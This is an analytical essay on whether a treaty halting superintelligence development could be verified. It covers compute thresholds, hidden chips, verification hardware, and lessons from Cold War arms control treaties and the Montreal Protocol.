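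Known AI companies would be easier to monitor. They could register their research plans in advance, admit full-time auditors and let an AI system review their code. If the AI system reported only suspected violations, a rival would learn less than it might from a human auditor. But inspectors would need to know that the system was checking all the code and that nobody could trick it. Scher also warns that governments could use such monitoring to suppress political opponents or legitimate research.

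Many ideas that work on a few chips fail at larger scales, so a secret project would eventually need more compute to test them. Inspectors could review the training runs at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods, which would prevent the project from applying its discoveries in the biggest data centres, but not in hidden ones.

There are also fairly few people to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI development. If their work became illegal, most would probably stop, and investors would withdraw. Scher informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level.

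That advantage could disappear as AI systems take over more of the research. A government with a capable model could then run a secret project with few people who might report it. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem because they could both run the AI systems that generate new ideas and test those ideas.

### How better methods change the limits

MIRI's draft would leave 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Each can perform about 10^15 useful operations a second, so together they would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, which even a large cluster would take a long time to reach.

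| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Ease of finding the site if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually possible |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Difficult |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Very difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Very difficult |

Satellites are much more useful for enforcing the 10^27 FLOP limit than the 10^24 FLOP limit. A site too small for them to find reliably would need years to reach the higher limit but might pass the lower one in days.

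The times in the table assume that methods stay the same. If algorithmic progress continued to cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, 16 chips would do the work of 48 after one year, 144 after two and 432 after three. By the third year, they could match the result of today's 10^24 FLOP run in about 27 days. To keep the original standard, the treaty would by then have to lower its limit from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one, which would bring ordinary computers within its scope. At the much faster rate that MIRI suggested in December 2025, the 16 chips would do the work of 960 after one year.

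A cluster equal to 432 H100s would still be tiny compared with those of the leading companies. The greater danger is that larger hidden sites would improve at the same rate. A site with 10,000 H100s would now need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but after three years of such progress it could get an equivalent result in about six weeks. The higher limit would then also be hard to enforce.

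Advocates reply that a threefold yearly gain assumes research continues as usual. If a ban slowed research to a tenth of its normal pace, in line with the more cautious end of Scher's guess, the 16 chips would do the work of about 22 after three years, not 432. But progress might not fall in proportion to effort, particularly if AI systems did the remaining research. The limits on chips therefore depend on the research ban, which inspectors would find harder to check than any other part of the treaty.

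### Whether hidden chips defeat the treaty

Sceptics can point to Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that even after further tracing, the owners of roughly a million leading AI chips would remain unknown. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for an AI treaty, yet they conclude that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips.

The total overstates what one secret project could use. If each chip drew about as much power as an H100, a million of them would need around a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. If governments tracked all new chips, the hidden stock would also stop growing, and they would mainly have to search for old chips when the treaty began. This is a strong reason to start tracking early, because every year of untracked sales adds to the number inspectors would have to find.

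Efficient training weakens the power argument, because a secret project has less need for one big data centre as developers get better at spreading a training run over many small sites. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of buildings and monitoring fairly small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that spreading out training will become easy and that methods will improve quickly, but still think governments could verify rules on data centres. Their conclusion is more convincing for declared chips than for hidden ones, because the devices they propose can't monitor a chip that nobody knows about.

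Defenders also argue that a treaty doesn't need perfect checks. A government that wanted to cheat would have to avoid detection by satellites, chip tracing, foreign spies and its own employees. If each of these had only a 30 percent chance of exposing a project, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 76 percent. In Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter one. Real methods are not fully independent, though, because a small, well-guarded project would be harder for all of them to find. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and no one has good evidence for the true figure.

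This disagreement is hard to resolve because the stakes are high. Governments could accept weak checks and improve them over time if a hidden project would take many years to become dangerous. But if it could reach superintelligence quickly, a single failure to detect it might be disastrous, and a government might reasonably demand more certainty than any current method offers.

### How long the missing tools would take

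In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical checks until engineers have built and thoroughly tested better ones. They also studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusions don't cover MIRI's 16-chip limit.

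The Oxford Martin report is broader in scope, but its estimate of a few years depends on leading governments paying for the work and installing the equipment. Scher is one of its many authors, so it is not entirely separate from MIRI's research either. The field is small enough that several people worked on both the main surveys and the experiments.

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers developing verification hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company is building a pilot system for re-running work on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing is testing equipment on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat it. Both companies have a commercial interest in verification, but Lucid's testers also publish negative results.

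In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate halt.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors, calls for research that both countries could trust. It says that finding arrangements acceptable to both will take more testing and discussion with public authorities. Joint development matters because neither government is likely to rely on a device that only its rival has examined.

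If the two governments agreed to a halt in 2027, they would probably have to check compliance at first through declarations, inspectors, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services. These could provide useful evidence about large, declared data centres, but the governments would have to give up considerable secrecy. Small clusters and research would remain much harder to check, even with several more years of work.

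## What Cold War arms control shows

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also had to check on each other without exposing their own secrets, yet they agreed to limit some of their most dangerous weapons. Advocates of a halt often cite this record. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) presents the arms talks of the 1970s as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake, and MIRI borrowed provisions from several Cold War treaties. But the two governments never agreed on the most ambitious plan, the Soviet Union secretly broke one treaty on a huge scale, and no treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

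| Agreement | Limit | Main checks | Time to negotiate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | No atomic bombs, and international control of dangerous nuclear work | An international authority with inspectors | Six months | Never adopted |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Freeze on long-range missile launchers | Satellites and other national technical means | Two and a half years | Expired in 1977 |
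| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites each | Satellites and other national technical means | Two and a half years | US withdrawal in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No biological weapons | None | About three years | Still in force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections | Seven years, with a break | US withdrawal in 2019 |
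| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, inspections and data exchanges | Nine years, with a break | Expired in 2009 |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the officials who wrote an earlier version had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they distrusted Moscow. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it.

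Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards. Neither government changed its position over the next six months. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

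Stalin probably never meant to accept the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, notes that in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. When American officials complained in late 1946 that the Soviet proposals lacked international control, he agreed to add inspectors. Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not either. A government can evidently support inspection in public without wanting the agreement that inspectors would enforce.

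*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals won't see a similar AI proposal as fair. MIRI's draft gives China a veto, unlike the Baruch Plan, which tried to take away the Soviet one. But the draft would also stop the race while the United States was ahead, which is what Moscow disliked most about the plan in 1946.

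Advocates can take some encouragement from how far the idea got. Hatz cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that the shock of the bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. That fits MIRI's expectation that political will could appear suddenly, but it also suggests that the opportunity might be brief and that a plan can fail even then.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

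The first successful limits came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze land-based long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and also limited submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

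SALT I did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to admit inspectors. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of checking compliance from outside the other side's territory. Both governments relied on national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with them or deliberately conceal anything from them. A similar proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the later agreement to improvements in satellites, which could by then count missile silos.

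The agreements also required Washington to give up little. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office pointed out that the freeze did not affect the only American missile programme under way. The Soviet Union was allowed more launchers, but the United States had more warheads and greater accuracy. Missile defence was also unpopular, and the Senate had come within one vote of stopping it in 1969. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements of this kind appealed simultaneously to people who wanted disarmament, stability or an American advantage. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Congress approved the Interim Agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, and a halt could be approved the same way.

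The freeze did not cover the MIRV, a missile carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target. By 1970 the United States had MIRVs ready to deploy, and the Soviet Union had not begun testing them. The Soviet ambassador later recalled that when he suggested a ban, Kissinger joked that it was very smart of him to propose banning something only the Americans had. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), the Nixon administration would discuss a ban only if it included on-site inspections, which it knew Moscow would refuse.

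Soviet engineers caught up on MIRVs (missiles carrying several separately targeted warheads) faster than Washington expected, and a Wilson Center study calls the American choice to pursue them self-defeating. Kissinger defended that choice in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, writing that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme that could answer the Soviet build-up. The episode suggests that in negotiations over a halt, a leading country may protect its advantage by demanding checks its rival can't accept. It also illustrates how limiting what satellites can count pushes competition into what they can't. Compute limits could likewise push developers towards better methods, which is why MIRI also wants to restrict research.

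Both governments kept observing the Interim Agreement for some years after it expired. They signed a successor, SALT II, in 1979, but President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice. President George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences against smaller powers.

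### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no formal verification system. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States gave up little by joining. Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary, and the Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1974.

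The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and much of it operated inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

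Of the treaties here, this one most resembles a ban on AI research, because laboratories can do forbidden work with ordinary equipment and describe it as medical research. Its history also weakens the hope that whistleblowers would soon expose a large secret project, since the one that violated this treaty ran for more than 15 years before an insider exposed it.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that American drug companies lobbied against inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001. AI companies would have similar reasons to object to inspections.

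### The INF Treaty and START I

Missiles on mobile launchers were harder to watch than missiles in silos because crews could move them at night, when satellites could not see them. A treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) therefore needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators proposed inspections at any time and place, but the Soviets refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

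In the second round, from 1985, the negotiators limited inspectors' access. Each country would keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, and a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors also needed to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their radiation differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had concluded that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

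By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union had to give up more missiles, which helped President Reagan win support for the treaty at home, as did his long record of hostility to communism. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kinds of missile.

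START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, went further by cutting the long-range arsenals. It required a dozen kinds of inspection and regular exchanges of data, including signals from missile tests. The US Senate approved it 93 to 6. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing and left weapons in four countries, which delayed the treaty's entry into force until December 1994. Both sides met the limits by 2001, and the treaty expired on schedule in 2009. START I is the best Cold War evidence that rivals can accept close inspection, but negotiating it took nine years, including a break, and the two sides signed it only when the Cold War was nearly over.

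### The collapse of limits and China's position

New START, which replaced START I, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides negotiated. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned him down. Trump's secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

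*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Washington had wanted a better agreement but ended up with none. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

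China has long refused to accept nuclear limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) links this reluctance to China's smaller arsenal, about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with around 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. Beijing held nuclear talks with Washington in November 2023 but declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

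On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first, which might suggest flexibility. But Trump said that morning that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000. He said that would be hard to do.

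China has joined some arms agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors visit its chemical plants. Those treaties impose the same ban on every member, whereas a cap on nuclear arsenals at their present size would leave China with fewer warheads than the United States. A halt treaty would ban superintelligence for both countries equally, but its freeze on chips and training would preserve an American advantage, so China might demand compensation, as it has over warheads.

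### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that expect to end up roughly level in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stay level. Coe and Vaynman argue that they don't because inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating would also show a rival how to win a war. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete in their view because a government could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect everything.

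In one model of arms control, a state might arm secretly while another monitors it. A deal must give the monitoring state enough information to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two states make no deal.

If the cost of a secret programme and the discounting of future payoffs are ignored, the condition for deterring a cheat is

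[p + d(1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G

where p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded, R is the reward for compliance that the cheat would lose, and G is the gain from success.

Suppose R is 10 and G is 50. If p is 10 percent, monitors need at least a 44 percent chance of detection. If p rises to 15 percent, they need 71 percent. If access good enough for more than 60 percent detection would expose the state to attack, a deal is possible only in the slower case, where p is 10 percent. Superintelligence could make both p and G large, so a treaty halting it would need very thorough monitoring.

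Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

In Iraq after 1991, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even though he had ended his weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons. They could make the same mistake about China if Beijing refused an inspection to protect political secrets rather than a hidden AI project.

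Other scholars blame domestic politics for the scarcity of treaties. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have a strong case only because monitoring is so often either too weak or too revealing. They chose their cases for variety, so their evidence shows that this trade-off has mattered in very different settings, but not how often it decides the result.

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that arms control fails because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and the United States wants to preserve it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even hostile states can keep a deal if monitoring is good enough and both prefer some available deal to continued competition. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that states need this preference before they can even discuss enforcement, and that neither nuclear rival currently has it.

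### How far the trade-off applies to data centres

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer when the sites are few, large, civilian and far from other secrets. They compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs, which takes large plants and a lot of time, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which a small team could do at any one of many military bases. Large AI training runs are more like making the material. Private companies run most of them at big sites, so inspectors need not enter military bases. AI research is more like building the weapon, because it is easy to move and hard to distinguish from permitted work. On this theory, the two governments would accept checks on training much more readily than checks on research.

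Even large data centres hold secrets that missile plants did not. The companies that run them may also serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and they hold private data on millions of customers. Copying a missile took factories and years of work even after a spy had learned how it worked, whereas a stolen copy of a trained model could be run almost at once. A halt would make stolen training methods less valuable while it lasted, because neither side could use them at scale, but they would regain their value as soon as either side broke out of it.

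The INF negotiators solved a version of this problem by replacing some inspection with better measurement. The power meters and network devices now in development follow the same approach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly suggests that inspectors check only a random sample of chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with the remote monitors. But a missile's radiation reveals its type, while no accepted measurement can detect in advance that an AI system will be harmful, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out. Inspectors can measure compute, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

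Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether each state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. MIRI's draft makes such a monitor harder to set up because it requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives to both governments.

Inspections would probably burden China more than the United States. American newspapers, courts and company reports reveal a great deal about data centres in the United States, so Beijing needs inspectors less than Washington does. China reveals less and wants to keep more hidden. The same imbalance existed in the Cold War, when Washington asked for inspections and Moscow resisted them until the late 1980s.

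### Alliances against a common threat

MIRI accepts that nuclear treaties are useful models for individual provisions but thinks they don't explain well why governments would join a halt. Nonproliferation prevents the spread of nuclear weapons but lets countries that already have them keep them, whereas a halt would bind the strongest powers too. MIRI's *The Coalition* therefore compares a halt to a defensive military alliance between former enemies. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in 1941, and China's Communists and Nationalists interrupted a civil war to fight Japan.

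The comparison explains why governments might accept heavy costs. At its peak, the Second World War consumed more than 40 percent of annual American output, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less. The comparison also explains why MIRI wants to permit the use of force. MIRI imagines one of the two governments being fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other having enough doubt to hesitate. Wealth and power would still tempt some companies or states too strongly for threats to deter them, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build superintelligence.

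MIRI acknowledges that the threat from AI is less clear than an invading army, is not external in the same way, and might not be possible to defeat. It expects the danger to become clearer with time. The wartime allies did not have to wait, because Germany and Japan had attacked them. With AI, each member of the coalition could also create the enemy.

Wartime allies also kept competing over decisive technology. The United States and Britain hid the atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union while all three were fighting Germany, and Soviet spies stole its secrets. In China, Communist and Nationalist troops allied against Japan were fighting each other by 1941 and resumed their civil war after Japan's defeat. These cases support MIRI's claim that enemies will cooperate against a danger they both recognise, but they are poor evidence that such partners would refrain from secretly building the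 most powerful weapon available, as a halt requires.

A reader of MIRI's essay proposed a weaker basis for cooperation. Even governments that expected to control superintelligence would fear a rival or a reckless third party getting it first, so Washington and Beijing might at least work together to keep it from everyone else. Such an agreement would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers promoted while keeping their own arsenals, and it would not stop the race between the two countries.

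### Banning something neither side has

SALT and START left each superpower with thousands of warheads. A few hidden missiles would have changed little, and the side that complied could still have retaliated. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the same amount of cheating matters less. A superintelligence halt sets the limit at zero, and if its advocates are right, a single violation could be irreversible.

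In some ways it is easier to give up a weapon that does not exist, because nobody has to dismantle it and no army depends on it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there, and the ABM Treaty prevented nationwide missile defences that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had built. But neither government badly wanted nuclear weapons in orbit, and missile defences needed huge radars that satellites could see. By contrast, several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence now.

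AI also differs from Cold War weapons in its civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma governments face when they want to restrain a military technology without losing its economic benefits. Negotiators faced this dilemma over aircraft between the world wars, because airliner factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers could have avoided it by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would no longer have had to tell civilian and military vehicles apart, but the economic cost would probably have been too high. MIRI's cap on training similarly restricts civilian models as well as military ones, though people could keep using existing AI.

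Nuclear negotiators also had evidence of danger that AI negotiators don't have. They had seen Hiroshima and lived through the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy thought had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments believed in the danger strongly enough to accept international inspections they would otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. In the work Hatz reviewed, the lack of a similar consensus about AI repeatedly appears as a limit of the nuclear comparison.

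Cold War treaties offer little guidance on how to end a halt. Finke examined START, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and several others, and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most only contain a procedure for a dissatisfied member to leave. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed initial period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. MIRI's draft would require members to wait a year and disable their large clusters before leaving.

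## What the Montreal Protocol shows

Unlike Cold War treaties, which limited weapons that only governments bought, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to the end of a family of chemicals that private companies sold worldwide. Nearly every country joined it, including China. Gan cites it among the evidence that countries can reach difficult agreements, and notes that it relied on terms the parties could check. The economist Scott Barrett is more cautious about copying it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he credits the treaty's design with much of its success but calls the starting conditions unusually favourable.

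### The ozone problem and the first cuts

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam because they were cheap and non-toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from ultraviolet light, so continued use of CFCs would cause more skin cancer.

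At the time, the United States used almost half of the world's CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in nonessential sprays in 1978. European governments refused to do the same. Their voters cared less about ozone, and Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports by its largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. When the United States proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays in 1983, it was asking other countries to accept a cost that American companies had already paid, and the talks stalled.

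In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. "The hole changed everything," Rowland said in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Scientists were still arguing about the hole's cause when serious negotiations began in December 1986. The Americans wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent and the Europeans wanted a freeze. In September 1987 they settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously the following March.

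In June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). This history supports starting with a limited agreement and tightening it, as in the staged path that accompanies MIRI's draft. But ozone depletion was slow enough for governments to correct a weak first deal, and they might not have as much time to correct a weak halt on superintelligence.

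### Why the United States would have gained by acting alone

Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about how strictly to control ozone-depleting chemicals until the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the costs. Sunstein reports similar estimates from the EPA.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
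|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States (1985 dollars) | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States (1985 dollars) | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

These figures rest on a forecast of more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if governments did nothing. The forecast was uncertain, but the benefits were so much larger than the costs that moderate errors would not have changed the conclusion. Acting alone, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent, but it would only have postponed the damage because other countries' emissions were growing.

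Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States had no incentive to cheat. It resembled the version of the AI race in which a government fears catastrophe so much that it would pause whatever its rival did. But a government that stopped AI development alone would have to fear that a rival would use AI to dominate it, a fear that countries giving up CFCs did not have.

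The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Prominent studies found that the treaty's costs to Americans would exceed its benefits, and it did not require China to cut its emissions. Sunstein argues that the difference between these estimates and those for the Montreal Protocol largely explains why the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate.

In a response summarised alongside Sunstein's article in 2008, Daniel Magraw objected that the two problems differ more than this comparison suggests and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* adds that a country's overall gain or loss doesn't always determine its policy. A treaty can benefit a country overall and still fail if a powerful industry expects to lose, but in the ozone case the most powerful company switched from opposing regulation to supporting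 it.

### DuPont's reversal

DuPont had almost a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs in the mid-1970s. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the company promised in 1975 to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that CFC-related businesses contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. In 1980 it helped organise a lobby against further regulation. Its chemists had already identified possible substitutes, but these were too toxic or too expensive to compete, and the company stopped funding the research.

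In 1986 DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company supported international limits but still opposed immediate reductions. In March 1988 its chairman rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Three weeks later, after an international panel had found ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

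DuPont said it decided to phase out CFCs because of the science. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas presents the phase-out as consistent with the company's support for a treaty that could respond to new findings. The timing supports this account, because managers acted within a week of the panel's report. But science doesn't fully explain why DuPont had accepted limits in 1986, when researchers still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

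The threat of American regulation was part of the reason US companies supported a treaty. In 1986, DuPont's environmental manager and the director of the industry lobby both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. A treaty would bind their European competitors too, and its cuts were milder than those the EPA wanted. US producers had already lost about 20 percent of the world market because the American ban on CFC sprays did not apply abroad.

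DuPont also had a commercial motive. The spray ban had left factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create the market. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had patented a process for making a leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 other patents around the time of the treaty.

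Fear of lawsuits from people with skin cancer might also have influenced DuPont, but Maxwell and Briscoe do not mention it. They argue that commercial interest, the ozone hole and the threat of regulation worked together, which seems more convincing than any single motive. The new science explains why DuPont acted when it did, and the prospect of selling substitutes made acting much easier.

DuPont profited less from the phase-out than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying its new chemicals, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Falkner (2005) points out that the industries that used CFCs mattered more as the phase-out went on, because they had to convert their products and factories.

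The treaty worked less well when industry did not expect to gain from a substitute, as with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Its producers and American farm businesses opposed a ban, scientists disagreed about whether the alternatives were good enough, and the United States pushed for exemptions.

Under MIRI's draft, AI companies could keep selling existing models but would have nothing better to sell in place of the models they had to stop developing. Plan A is closer to the ozone bargain, because companies could sell steadily better models until the mid-2030s. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would gain from regulation and forming "coalitions of the green and the greedy". Makers of verification equipment would gain from a halt, but they are tiny compared with the companies that would lose.

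### Trade restrictions, payments and China

If only some countries had given up CFCs, factories could have moved to the others. The Protocol therefore limited both each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. It also banned trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them. According to Barrett, members never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough. Other countries believed the threat because carrying it out would have helped members keep production from moving abroad.

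China and India objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs. Sunstein suggests that some developing countries also had less to gain, since the extra skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatened people with light skin. The 1987 treaty let developing countries increase their use of CFCs for ten years before cutting it, but China still stayed out.

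At the 1990 meeting in London, richer members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. UNEP planners had estimated that existing members would need about $120 million over three years, plus another $100–120 million if China, India, Brazil and others joined. Britain offered $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Chinese delegate said he would recommend joining. In June 1991 China announced that it would join, and the parties raised the fund to $200 million, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1991).

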